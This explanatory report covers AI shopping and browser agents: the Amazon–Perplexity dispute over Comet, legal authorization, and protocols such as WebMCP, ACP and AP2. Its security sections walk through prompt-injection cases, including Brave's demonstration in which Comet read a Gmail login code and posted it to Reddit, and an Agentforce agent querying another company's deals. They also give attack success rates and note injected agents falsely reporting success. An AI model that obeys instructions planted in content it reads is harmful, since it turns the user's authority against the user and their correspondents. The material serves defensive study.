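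In its October letter, Amazon (2025) said that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories, while disclaiming responsibility for the security of that data. The terms don't show what Perplexity actually did. Comet's handling of data has since drawn at least one complaint. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports that users sued over whether a setting that controls access to their browsing history really works. That case is also unproven and concerns Perplexity's duties to its own users, but it makes Amazon's worry less abstract than it looked to the appeal judges.

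Amazon also wants to control how its shop works. In the letter, it complained that Comet didn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way to the customer, which can speed up delivery and avoid a separate shipment. If customers blame Amazon for a clumsy purchase, Amazon bears some of the harm from a tool it did not choose.

In September 2026 Amazon also blocked Meta's agent Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported the block. According to Constantin, an Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants and online travel agencies do with airlines. The travel comparison doesn't help Amazon much, since the Italian competition authority fined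 Ryanair for obstructing online agencies. Comet also works inside the customer's own account, unlike a travel agency.

### Whether an agent has to identify itself

No general duty in US federal law seems to require a shopping agent to identify itself to a website, and the Ninth Circuit did not create one. Perplexity's refusal to identify the assistant did not make Perplexity the one accessing Amazon. Amazon can require identification in its terms, but it would have to enforce them as a contract, and the remedies for breach of contract are usually milder than those for hacking. Perplexity could also object that Amazon had already said it would not admit the assistant, so an honest user-agent string would have got it blocked.

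European banking rules handled this better by giving payment companies a right of access and a duty to identify themselves. A similar rule for shops would let Amazon record which agent placed an order and block one that misbehaved. Someone would have to decide when a block was justified, however, and a shop has a stronger claim to choose how it sells its products than a bank has to withhold a customer's own transactions.

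### The case for letting users choose their tools

Perplexity told the courts that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Ines may open Amazon in any browser she likes, and she doesn't need Amazon's permission to have a password manager fill in her login or a screen reader read out the page. If a letter from Amazon could make the developer of one such tool a computer criminal, a letter to the maker of an ad blocker could arguably do the same. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), the company's appeal centres on the concern that websites could use criminal law to block competing technology their users had chosen to install.

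Perplexity also argued that the CFAA does not bar companies from accessing publicly available websites. This argument was weaker because Comet was entering password-protected accounts.

Several organisations with no stake in shopping supported Perplexity. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The Knight Institute explains that journalists and researchers study online platforms with browser extensions and similar tools, and often rely on users who volunteer access to their accounts. A platform that dislikes an investigation could send the researchers the same kind of letter that Amazon sent Perplexity. A second group, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Firefox maker Mozilla, filed *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

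These arguments are strongest for tools that help a person do something herself. A screen reader doesn't choose a brand of battery or spend money. As assistants do more with less direction, "Ines used a tool" describes what happened less completely. The Ninth Circuit left open the possibility of a different answer when an agent has more autonomy.

### Advertising and Amazon's own shopping agent

Perplexity accuses Amazon of protecting the "pervasive advertising" it shows its customers. This is plausible given how much Amazon earns from advertising. Its 2024 annual report lists $56.2 billion in advertising revenue, almost 9 percent of its $638 billion in sales. Much of this comes from sellers who pay, usually per click, for prominent places in search results. An agent told to find the cheapest well-reviewed batteries may skip those places. It may also click on one without being open to persuasion,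 and the seller then pays for an advertisement that no person considered.

If agents took over a tenth of all shopping on Amazon and sellers stopped paying to reach those customers, Amazon would lose at most about $5.6 billion a year at the 2024 level of advertising revenue. The actual loss would be lower because that revenue includes video advertising, and sellers might pay for other ways to influence an agent. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* adds that agents also threaten Amazon's direct relationship with shoppers and its control of the data it uses to sell to them. Amazon told reporters that agents such as Muse bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products that ignore their shopping history. That can be a real loss to a customer, but personalisation also increases Amazon's sales.

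Amazon uses shopping agents itself. Its Buy for Me feature offers customers products from other shops, and an agent completes the purchase on the shop's website. Some small retailers complained in January 2026 that Amazon had listed their products without asking, and Amazon answered that they could opt out. In March it began accepting product feeds from merchants who wanted to appear in Shop Direct, its section for goods it does not carry, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Forrester links these features to a change in how Americans shop, reporting that in February 71 percent of online adults said they had used Google to search for products in the past month, compared with 54 percent for Amazon.

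Amazon could say it is only asking Perplexity for the same right to opt out. But it was willing to start buying from shops that had not agreed to take part, while it expected Perplexity to stay away unless it had permission. Amazon's security concerns may be sincere, but it would have had a strong reason to block Comet even without them.

### Why the location of the browser matters

The August ruling gives developers a legal reason to use the screen, if it is on the customer's own machine. To make Comet faster, Perplexity's servers could take Ines's session cookie and send Amazon the same requests its pages send, without drawing the pages. Comet would then need far fewer screenshots, but the requests would come from Perplexity's systems, as Power's did. An official API would avoid this problem because a developer with a contract is authorized. But Amazon decides whether to offer one, so the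 legal advantage of the screen matters most where a site's owner has refused to provide an API.

Comet was already in use a year before the ruling, so the ruling can't explain why Perplexity designed it this way, but it may influence developers who are choosing a design now. Some agents work in a browser on the developer's servers, as OpenAI's early agent Operator did, and can keep working when the customer's laptop is closed. Cooley warns that agents carry more legal risk if they do not use the customer's computer as a relay. The Ninth Circuit has not decided whether the developers of such agents "access" the sites the agents visit.

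There is a fair argument that the law shouldn't depend on where the browser runs. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, recalls the Cablevision case, in which customers of a cable company recorded television programmes on the company's machines. A different federal appeals court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. By the same reasoning, Ines would be the one accessing Amazon even if her browser ran in a data centre, since she would give the same order and get the same batteries.

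Goldman also recalls a case that points the other way. In 2007 Ticketmaster won against RMG. The facts are murky, but as he interprets them, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and relayed their requests through its own network addresses to avoid being blocked. The more a developer does to get its customers' requests through, the more likely a court is to treat the developer as the one acting. Goldman expects this line to be hard to predict, leading to inconsistent rulings and expensive defences.

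Muse may be closer to that line than Comet. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, while Meta says it keeps the credentials in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. If Muse logs in from Meta's servers, Meta can't rely on the fact that protected Perplexity in August, which was that Comet logged in from the customer's own browser. A developer that wants the most legal protection therefore has to run its agent in that browser, where it is hardest for the site to recognise.

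### What users themselves risk

The Ninth Circuit decided that the user accesses Amazon, so the legal question is now about Ines rather than Perplexity. She has an account and permission to use it, so she probably does not violate the CFAA merely by letting an agent click for her. Even under *Power Ventures*, breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself to violate the Act. Amazon would also struggle to show that one shopper had cost it $5,000. Her position would be weaker if Amazon closed her account and she had an agent use a new one, because Amazon would then have withdrawn her own permission.

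Her contract with Amazon is the more immediate risk. The message that Muse users saw in September said that an unauthorized agent violated conditions they had agreed to as customers. Amazon is unlikely to sue its customers, because the damages would be tiny and the publicity bad. But it can close or restrict an account without going to court, and a customer who relies on that account for subscriptions or digital purchases could lose access to them.

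Goldman worries that if many websites add such terms, people would have to check whether each site they visit allows their browser's assistant. He also sees why the law might support an owner that has stated its wishes as clearly as Amazon has. Ines may not know that she has agreed to anything, because Comet looks like a browser and she accepted Amazon's conditions long before she had an agent.

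## An agent inside a logged-in browser

The Ninth Circuit treated Comet as acting with its user's authority. In an ordinary browser, that authority covers every account the user is logged in to. Suppose Ines is logged in to her email, her bank and a shop in one browser, and asks its assistant to summarise this morning's email. The assistant holds the sessions for all three accounts, although it only has to read a few messages, and those messages could come from anyone who knows her address.

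### What the sessions allow

| Account | What the summary needs | What the session also allows |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Reading this morning's messages | Reading years of older ones, sending, forwarding and deleting |
| Bank | Nothing | Reading statements, starting payments |
| Shop | Nothing | Buying with a saved card, changing the delivery address |

Nobody tells the three services that Ines asked for a summary. If the assistant opens a message and then forwards it to a stranger, the email provider receives two valid requests from her session and has no basis for refusing the second as outside the task. The assistant's maker has to set any limits stricter than those that apply to Ines herself.

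Services still have some defences of their own. When a bank requires a one-time code to pay a new recipient, sending the code to a phone the agent can't read stops the agent, but the code does little if it goes to an email account open in another tab.

### The confused deputy

The computer scientist Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler ran on a shared commercial computer and had permission to write in a directory that also held the billing records. A user told it to save output under the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because it holds authority for one purpose and misuses it for somebody else.

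An agent in a logged-in browser can become a confused deputy through prompt injection. If an email contains the sentence "forward these messages", an ordinary email program only displays it. A language model receives both Ines's request and the contents of her messages as text, and has to judge which parts are instructions from her. If it judges wrongly, it carries out a stranger's instruction with her authority.

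Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. The same email can go to a thousand inboxes and affect every agent that reads it and follows the instruction. According to the card, any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed.

Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one site from reading another site's data, so a shop's page can't read Ines's bank balance in the next tab. The policy restricts pages, but an agent that works across tabs can carry data between them. University of Washington researchers tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

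### Brave's test of Comet

The browser company Brave published the best-known demonstration in August 2025. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe asking Comet to summarise a Reddit post that had instructions for an AI assistant in one of its comments. The user clicked once to request the summary, and Comet then followed the instructions without further input. It opened the user's Perplexity account, read a login code in the user's signed-in Gmail account, and posted the code and the user's email address in a Reddit reply. Anyone who saw the reply could have taken over the Perplexity account.

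Gmail and Reddit received ordinary requests from a logged-in user. The attacker didn't need a stolen password or a flaw in either site, so Perplexity had to fix the problem. Its first fix came within two days of Brave's report, but Brave found it incomplete. The weakness appeared to be gone by August 13, but Brave tested again after publishing on August 20 and found that Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed it.

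Brave had an interest in a competitor's weaknesses because it was building its own browsing agent, but Perplexity acknowledged this one. Brave's next report, on Comet and other AI browsers, described attacks using instructions in screenshots that a person wouldn't notice. Reading pixels instead of the page's text therefore doesn't protect an agent. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* quotes the report's conclusion that the problem affects AI browsers as a category.

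### How often attacks succeed

A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but not that it is common. Developers and researchers have since measured success rates, which depend heavily on whether the attacker can revise a failed attack, how many attempts the test allows, and whether the product's safeguards are on.

Anthropic's browser test for Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, used 110 scenarios with ten attempts at each. Its testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the newer ones. The company ran the test once without safeguards and once in "auto mode", which checks the content the model reads and the actions it requests. *BrowseSafe++*, published in October 2026, tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks with an attacker that could adapt. Each time, the attacker started with a fixed attack and then revised it, for up to 64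 attempts in all.

| Test | Model | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser test | Fable 5.1 | Fixed attacks, no safeguards | 2.64% of attempts |
| Anthropic's browser test | Fable 5.1 | Fixed attacks, auto mode | 0% of attempts |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Claude Sonnet 5 | First, fixed attack | 2.05% of tasks |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Claude Sonnet 5 | Up to 64 attempts, revised | 30.66% of tasks |
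| *BrowseSafe++* | GPT-5.5 | First, fixed attack | 0.49% of tasks |
| *BrowseSafe++* | GPT-5.5 | Up to 64 attempts, revised | 65.23% of tasks |

The other five agents in *BrowseSafe++* did worse, with adapted attacks succeeding on 79 to 95 percent of tasks. Of all seven agents, fixed attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5.5, yet adapted attacks succeeded against it on almost two-thirds of the tasks. A low score against fixed attacks therefore doesn't reliably predict how an agent will do against a persistent attacker. Anthropic's zero has the same limitation, because auto mode stopped every attack in the set but nobody had designed those attacks to get past it.

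An attack's chance of success also depends on the attacker's goal. *BrowseSafe++* separates attacks that only change the agent's answer from those that change something in an application. Against Sonnet 5, the first kind succeeded on 40.57 percent of tasks and the second on 7.90 percent. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 96.86 and 83.51 percent. So Ines is more likely to get a false summary than to have her messages forwarded, though a summary that presents a fake invoice as genuine can still cost her money.

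Anthropic's attempts were not independent of each other. If each had succeeded with the same 2.64 percent probability, about 26 of the 110 scenarios would have had at least one success:

110 × (1 − 0.9736^10) ≈ 26

The 29 successes came from only ten scenarios. Most attacks never worked, but a few worked repeatedly. An attacker gains more by finding one of those few, which they can then send to many people, than by repeating an average attack.

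Another safeguard unintentionally left users more exposed to these attacks. When Anthropic's filters for dangerous cyber or biology requests stop Fable 5.1 from answering, an older model takes over. This happened in about 16 percent of the attempts, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks.

Tests of fixed attacks also go out of date. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack from its original browser test succeeded against Claude Fable 5, even without the added safeguards. Attacks from the newer set succeeded against the same model in 6.04 percent of attempts. The success rate against Claude Opus 5 also rose when the security firm Gray Swan updated its benchmark. The Decoder gave the rate after 15 attempts as 2.0 percent. It was 4.8 percent in the September version, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

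*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports encouraging results from a small test of fixed, handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On tasks with a valid check, none of the 16 attacks on each model succeeded, and changing the safety instructions in the prompt made no difference for Sonnet 4.6. But with so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 17 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, assuming the attempts were independent.

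Agents that control the whole screen have become much better at resisting injection attacks. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, without safeguards, succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 percent of the time by the 200th. With safeguards, the success rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1 percent. In September, an attacker trained on the test's own 14 scenarios made 200 attempts at each against Fable 5.1, and only 2 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. The attackers may have differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

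Even a small rate matters to someone who sends the same email to many people. In Gray Swan's September results, a single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, without safeguards specific to injection. If a thousand people used such an agent and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would follow the email's instruction would be 63 percent:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

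Comparisons between companies are harder, because most publish less. For models from the first half of 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI reported an injection test only for connectors, using known attacks, and that Google reported none. In Gray Swan's September results, which Anthropic published, the best model from a company other than Anthropic was Gemini 3.7 Flash, against which attacks had a 9.2 percent success rate after 15 attempts. For most others, the rate was between 24 and 53 percent. Results also depend on the judging method. *INFUSE* (2026), a broader test of agentic systems, found that an average of 19.6 percent of attacked runs ended in a compromise when a language model judged them, and 15.4 percent when fixed rules did.

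### Injection on the API route

Agents that use APIs also read untrusted text. An email contains the same words whether the agent reads it through a connector or on a screen, and the model has the same difficulty identifying who wrote the instructions in it.

Test results differ on which route is more vulnerable. In Gray Swan's September benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1 percent of the time after 15 attempts when the agent worked on a screen, 0.3 percent when it wrote code, and never when it called tools. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness on a Gray Swan benchmark was also in graphical computer use. But when Gray Swan trained attackers for particular environments, a coding attacker succeeded in 9.26 percent of attempts against Fable 5.1, and the screen attacker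 in 0.07 percent. A stronger coding attacker succeeded in 56.87 percent.

The fallback model is a better explanation for these results than the API route, even though coding agents work mainly through written commands. The fallback model handled 95 percent of the requests in the first coding test, and every successful attack in both tests came through it. None succeeded when Fable 5.1 answered directly. The difference between the figures for the two routes is therefore largely a difference between models.

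Reco, a security vendor, found an example in the customer records of Salesforce's Agentforce. A user asked an agent running on Fable to draft a follow-up to a sales lead. Someone had planted a note in the lead's record with an instruction to look up another company's deals, and the agent did so with a correctly formed function call. Its system prompt included an instruction to treat the contents of records as data and never follow instructions in them. The function accepted any company's name, so the interface didn't limit the search to the customer the user was working on. Reco has reason to publicise such failures, and one case doesn't show how often they happen, but it does show that they can happen with structured calls.

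The API route is safer only if its permissions are narrow. Compare three ways Ines could set up the agent that summarises her email:

| What the agent holds | What an injected email could lead it to do |
|---|---|
| A browser logged in to email, bank and shop | Forward messages, start a payment, place an order |
| Tokens for full use of email, bank payments and shop orders | The same |
| A token for reading email, and no other tools | Give Ines a false summary |

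The third agent may be just as easy to fool, but it does less harm because the email service won't let it forward anything and it can't reach the bank. A read-only token still usually covers the whole mailbox, including login codes and old messages, so the token becomes much more dangerous if Ines also gives the agent a way to send data out.

A user can also limit a browser agent's access, though less precisely. If Ines creates a separate browser profile and signs in only to her email there, the agent no longer has her bank or shop sessions. It can still send and delete messages, because the session that lets it read email also lets it do those things. Even so, an agent limited to that profile is safer than an API agent with tokens for payments and orders.

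*Computer-Using Agents (CUAs)*, documentation from the login and access software vendor Ping Identity, rates API-driven agents as better on almost every point. Its table lists short-lived tokens and minimal permissions for API-driven agents, but shared accounts and long sessions for computer-use agents. This compares well-managed API access with badly managed screen access. An API key can also be broad, shared and valid for years, and a company can give a computer-use agent its own restricted account, as some did with office automation bots.

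Zhu and Cai distinguish action coverage, the range of things an agent can do, from assurance, which includes authorization, verification and recovery. Connecting an agent to more services through MCP increases its coverage but doesn't by itself limit what it may do with them. APIs do make such limits easier to enforce. Reco's agent ignored a rule in its prompt, but a server could have blocked the query.

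### What the records can answer after a wrong purchase

Suppose Ines finds a £95 charge on her card for a coffee grinder she doesn't remember ordering. As with her change of address, the shop's log shows an ordinary visit if her agent used the website, or a named client and the exact arguments it sent if the agent used an API.

On either route, the agent's maker may also have a history of the task, including the conversation and the agent's actions. For a screen agent it may include screenshots. A simplified history might look like this:

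```
10:02:05  request        summarise this morning's email
10:02:31  read           message 14, unknown sender
10:02:40  opened         shop website
10:03:12  clicked        "Buy now": coffee grinder, 95 GBP
10:03:12  confirmation   not requested
```

The three records answer different questions:

| Question | Shop's log, screen route | Shop's log, API route | Agent's history |
|---|---|---|---|
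| Did the order come through Ines's account? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did an agent place it? | Not reliably | Yes, if only the agent uses that token | Yes |
| What exactly did the shop receive? | The submitted form | The exact arguments | What the agent sent, or the clicks it made |
| What had Ines asked for? | No | No | Yes |
| What had the agent read beforehand? | Only the shop's pages | Only the shop's replies | Yes, if the maker kept it |
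| Did Ines confirm the order? | No | Only if the request includes proof | Yes, if the maker recorded it |

The shop received neither Ines's instruction nor the suspicious email, so anyone trying to find out why the agent bought the grinder needs the agent's history, whichever route it took.

That history has weaknesses as evidence, because the maker controls it and may be one of the parties at fault. Screenshots can also contain bank balances and private messages, so keeping them for months creates a new risk for the people the record should protect. If agents signed their web requests, the shop's log could name the agent on the screen route too, but it still wouldn't include what Ines had asked for.

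Zhu and Cai offer a useful way to decide what a complete record should contain. They describe a working agent as a system with four parts:

S = (M, H, E, U)

M is the model. H is the harness, the surrounding software that manages permissions, tools and safeguards. E is the environment, such as the shop's website, and U is the person or institution that delegates the task. In the grinder case, the investigator would need to know which model acted, which safeguards were on, what the pages and messages contained, and what Ines had asked for. In Anthropic's browser test, Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5.1 in 11 percent of attempts, so the model that clicked "Buy now" may not be the one Ines selected.

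They also argue that checks should compare the result with the user's goal and limits instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. An injected agent may report that it completed the task because it mistook the attacker's instruction for part of the task. The attack may also harm people who don't use the agent. If the agent forwards a year of Ines's email, her correspondents lose their privacy too, though they never chose the agent and can't see its history.

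### Safeguards in current products

After the Comet test, Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers keep the user's instructions separate from page content, check each proposed action against the request, ask the user before sensitive actions, and isolate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of these recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Atlas launched in October 2025 with a mode that lets the agent work without the user's logins.

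Anthropic's Chrome extension blocks actions that don't match what the user asked for. This adds some of the limits that a logged-in session lacks, since a request for an email summary gives the agent no reason to buy anything. The check works less well for broad requests. If Ines asks the agent to "deal with" her email, she might want it to pay an invoice or forward a document.

Auto mode adds a check on incoming content. If each of the two checks missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were independent, only one attack in a hundred would get past both, but independence is doubtful because an instruction that resembles a normal request may fool both. The benefit of the incoming check also varied between tests. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, it cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87 to 12.80 percent. In the screen test, the rate was 0.07 percent with or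 without it.

Site lists and site approvals, like those in Anthropic's products, limit where the agent may act. According to wonderingaboutai's *Is Claude Cowork safe?*, Cowork also asks before deleting files. If Ines approves only her email site, the agent must ask again before using the shop, even though she is signed in there. A separate browser profile gives firmer protection because it doesn't rely on the agent's software to avoid sessions that are already open.

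Confirmations before purchases or messages rely on Ines to notice the agent's mistakes. Little seems to have been published on how well people review requests from browser agents, but research on older browser warnings suggests that design matters a great deal. In a 2013 field study of Chrome and Firefox, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that users clicked through about 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only a third of Firefox's. Those warnings interrupted people who wanted to reach a page, and many were false alarms, so a request to spend £95 may get more attention.

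The number of requests probably matters too. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day, and one request in a thousand is harmful. Ines would see a harmful one about every 25 days, after approving roughly a thousand good ones, and would have little reason to read each carefully. If the agent asks only about payments and messages to new recipients, she might get three requests a week and read them all. Claude Code now defaults to auto mode, which leaves more of the routine decisions to a classifier. Zhu and Cai warn that a takeover button does not by itself prove that a person has effective control, and the same applies to an "Approve" button.

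If the agent writes the payment confirmation, a prompt injection may cause it to misstate the amount or recipient. A bank can instead show the actual amount and recipient on Ines's phone, outside the agent's control. EU payment rules already require this for most online payments, and tie the approval code to that amount and recipient, so changing either makes the code invalid. The check works whether the agent clicked through the bank's website or called its API. An email provider could ask for similar approval before forwarding a whole mailbox, but this would annoy customers who set up forwarding themselves.

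## New interfaces built for agents

Many site owners might accept agents if they could choose which functions to offer and see who was calling them. Since 2025, browser makers, AI developers and payment companies have published several interfaces with that aim. WebMCP lets a page offer functions to an agent in the customer's browser. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) let an agent order from a shop's servers. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signed proof of what the customer approved. Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its requests so that a site can recognise it.

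### How WebMCP works

WebMCP is a proposed browser API that lets a page register some of its functions as "tools", which an agent in the browser can call instead of looking for the right buttons. Brosset (2026), who works on Microsoft's Edge browser, describes it as a joint effort by Microsoft and Google.

Suppose Ines's shop wants agents to be able to change a delivery address. Its order page could include this code:

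```
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "change_delivery_address",
  description: "Change the address of an order that has not shipped",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      order:    { type: "string" },
      street:   { type: "string" },
      city:     { type: "string" },
      postcode: { type: "string" }
    },
    required: ["order", "street", "city", "postcode"]
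  },
  async execute(input) {
    return await saveAddress(input);  // same code as the "Save" button
  }
});
```

According to *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide to the proposal, the agent requests a list of the page's tools from the browser, chooses one and fills in the arguments. The browser then runs the page's function in the user's session. In this example, the shop receives the same request it would have if Ines had clicked "Save". The agent gets the result as data, so it doesn't have to look for a message at the top of the page.

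A developer can also add a few attributes to an existing HTML form, and the browser builds the tool from the form's fields. Osman points out that a tool made this way can't get out of sync with the page, because the form itself defines the tool. The JavaScript version is more flexible and suits tasks that don't look like forms, such as filtering a list of products, but the developer has to keep the tool in sync with the page.

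Tool descriptions take up space in the model's prompt, so developers have reason to keep them short. InfoQ (2026) lists recommended limits of 500 characters for a description and 1,500 for a tool's output. Google (2026) also acknowledges in its documentation that an agent has to open a page to find out whether the page has any tools.

Despite its name, WebMCP borrows only the format of MCP's tool descriptions. Its tools run inside a web page, while an MCP server normally runs on a company's own computers. A year before the proposal, *WEBMCP* (Perera, 2025) tested an unrelated "webMCP", a static file that lists a page's buttons and fields. The file reduced the text a model had to read by about two-thirds, but that result isn't evidence about the proposed browser API.

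### What the shop can see and control

WebMCP structures the agent's actions but doesn't make them easier to attribute. When the agent calls a tool, the shop's log shows Ines's session, as it does when she clicks. Because the tool is the shop's own code, the shop can record that a tool made the request, but it can't record the agent's name. In the April 2026 draft of the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group's specification, *WebMCP*, the tool's function receives the arguments and an object for asking the user to confirm something, neither of which identifies the agent.

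The agent also isn't limited to these tools. If the shop offers a tool for changing an address but none for cancelling an order, the agent can still click "Cancel" in the same session. If a site switches the tools off, which takes a single setting, the agent can keep clicking.

A developer can mark a tool as read-only to help agents decide when a call is safe, but the agent has to trust that label. The specification acknowledges that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". Hidde quotes this passage from Apple's browser engineers in *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*. A dishonest shop could describe a tool as checking a price and have it place an order. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI reviews every tool call in ChatGPT's browser for safety and applies its usual rules for purchases and deletions.

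Honest sites can also make mistakes. InfoQ warns that an agent may expose gaps in permissions that human judgment had covered up. For example, a shop might show its "Refund" button only for recent orders but never check the date on its server. Customers wouldn't notice the missing check because they see no button for older orders, but an agent that calls a refund tool directly might get money back for an order from three years ago.

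### Browser support and adoption

WebMCP is still an experiment. On November 5, 2026, the unofficial guide listed Chrome and Edge as running origin trials, which let sites sign up to test an unfinished feature with their visitors. ChatGPT's desktop app supported the tools, and the browser Brave had an experimental version. Chrome's trial covers versions 149 to 156, and Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) estimated in May that WebMCP would ship in version 157. Edge's trial was due to expire on November 17, according to Microsoft's *WebMCP*.

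Grigsby (2026) reported in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* that the engineers behind Apple's Safari formally opposed WebMCP in June. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has shown interest but hasn't settled its position. web-platform-dx's *document.modelContext*, a page that tracks which features work across the major browsers, rates WebMCP as very unlikely to work in all of them in its current form.

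Developers who adopted WebMCP early have had to rewrite their code. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) lists functions that were removed from the draft in March and describes how the whole API later moved to a different part of the browser. The draft comes from a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, and isn't yet on the path to becoming a standard.

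The largest known deployment of WebMCP is by Shopify, which runs the software behind many online shops. In August it turned on WebMCP tools for every shop that uses its standard page templates, and merchants didn't have to install anything. According to Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026), agents can now search the catalogue, manage the shopper's cart and go to checkout, all in the tab the shopper has open.

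In August, Google's Dominic Farolino reported in a review by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG) that sites in Chrome's trial had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times, compared with about 20,000 registrations for the form-based version (W3C TAG, *Incubation*, 2026). The numbers show which version developers prefer, but they are weak evidence of how much agents use the tools, because a page registers its tools again every time it loads. If each page had eight tools, 172 million registrations would mean 21.5 million page loads, which a few busy sites could produce without any agent calling a tool.

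There seem to be no public figures for the share of agents' visits that use WebMCP or any other structured route. MCP Playground Online's *WebMCP in 2026* (2026) calls WebMCP "a standard without users". That was harsh even in summer, given ChatGPT's support, but that support has limits. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT’s Browser* reports that the feature required particular models and wasn't available to Enterprise customers or universities.

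### Ordering through a shop's servers

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published ACP in September 2025. An order takes four steps:

1. Ines picks a coffee grinder in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT asks the shop's server to open a checkout for it.
2. The shop replies with the price, tax and delivery options, and sends an updated version after every change.
3. Ines confirms. ChatGPT sends the shop a payment token that works only at that shop, up to a set amount and until a set time.
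4. The shop accepts or refuses the order, charges the token and returns an order number.

The shop remains the seller and can reject an order. It records ChatGPT as the client and logs exactly what ChatGPT ordered, but not the conversation in which Ines described what she wanted.

Google and Shopify announced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026. A shop that uses it publishes a file at a fixed address on its website, listing the functions it supports, such as checkout or order tracking. An agent reads the file and uses the functions that both sides support. If a purchase needs something UCP doesn't cover, such as booking a slot for a sofa delivery, the shop can fall back on its human-facing interface by returning a link to its own checkout page, where the customer finishes the order.

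Digital Applied (2026) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Stripe among UCP's backers. Amazon was suing Perplexity at the time, but the two positions are compatible because a shop that uses UCP decides which functions to offer, a choice Amazon did not have with Perplexity's Comet browser.

Merchant counts for these protocols can mislead. In March 2026, Shopify enrolled all eligible American merchants in its sales channel for AI assistants and let them opt out, according to *Shopify Agentic Storefronts April 2026* (Fuad, 2026). The number of enrolled shops therefore reflects Shopify's default setting more than merchants' own decisions.

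OpenAI's own checkout shows that enrolment can far exceed use. OpenAI launched ACP together with Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT, and said more than a million Shopify merchants would follow. Only about a dozen had reportedly gone live by March 2026, when OpenAI scaled the feature back. It said the first version hadn't been flexible enough, and that merchants could use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products. Walmart, which had offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, told *Wired* that shoppers completed purchases there at a third of the rate of those who clicked through to its website.

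Structured data for product search seems to be doing better. Digital Applied repeats a claim by Shopify that AI searches using its product catalogue lead to purchases twice as often as those using scraped data. Shopify has an interest in that comparison, but the pattern resembles Ryanair's agreements with online agencies, in that sellers willingly share product details but are more protective of the checkout.

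### Signed proof of what the customer wanted

Google published the AP2 protocol in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies. A bank or shop may know what an agent bought but not what its user had allowed. AP2 addresses this with a mandate, a small document that the user's device signs with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the document since.

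In the original version, the mandate depends on whether Ines is present. If she is, the shop sends the final cart with its prices, and she signs that. If she wants the agent to buy something later without her, she signs her conditions in advance. Simplified, they might read:

```
buy:       running shoes, size 39
maximum:   200 GBP
before:    Friday 18:00
signed by: Ines's phone
```

The bank and the card network receive another mandate showing that an agent took part and whether the user was present. If the agent buys a £180 coat, the payment is within the limit, but Ines can use the signed conditions, which specify "running shoes", as evidence for her complaint.

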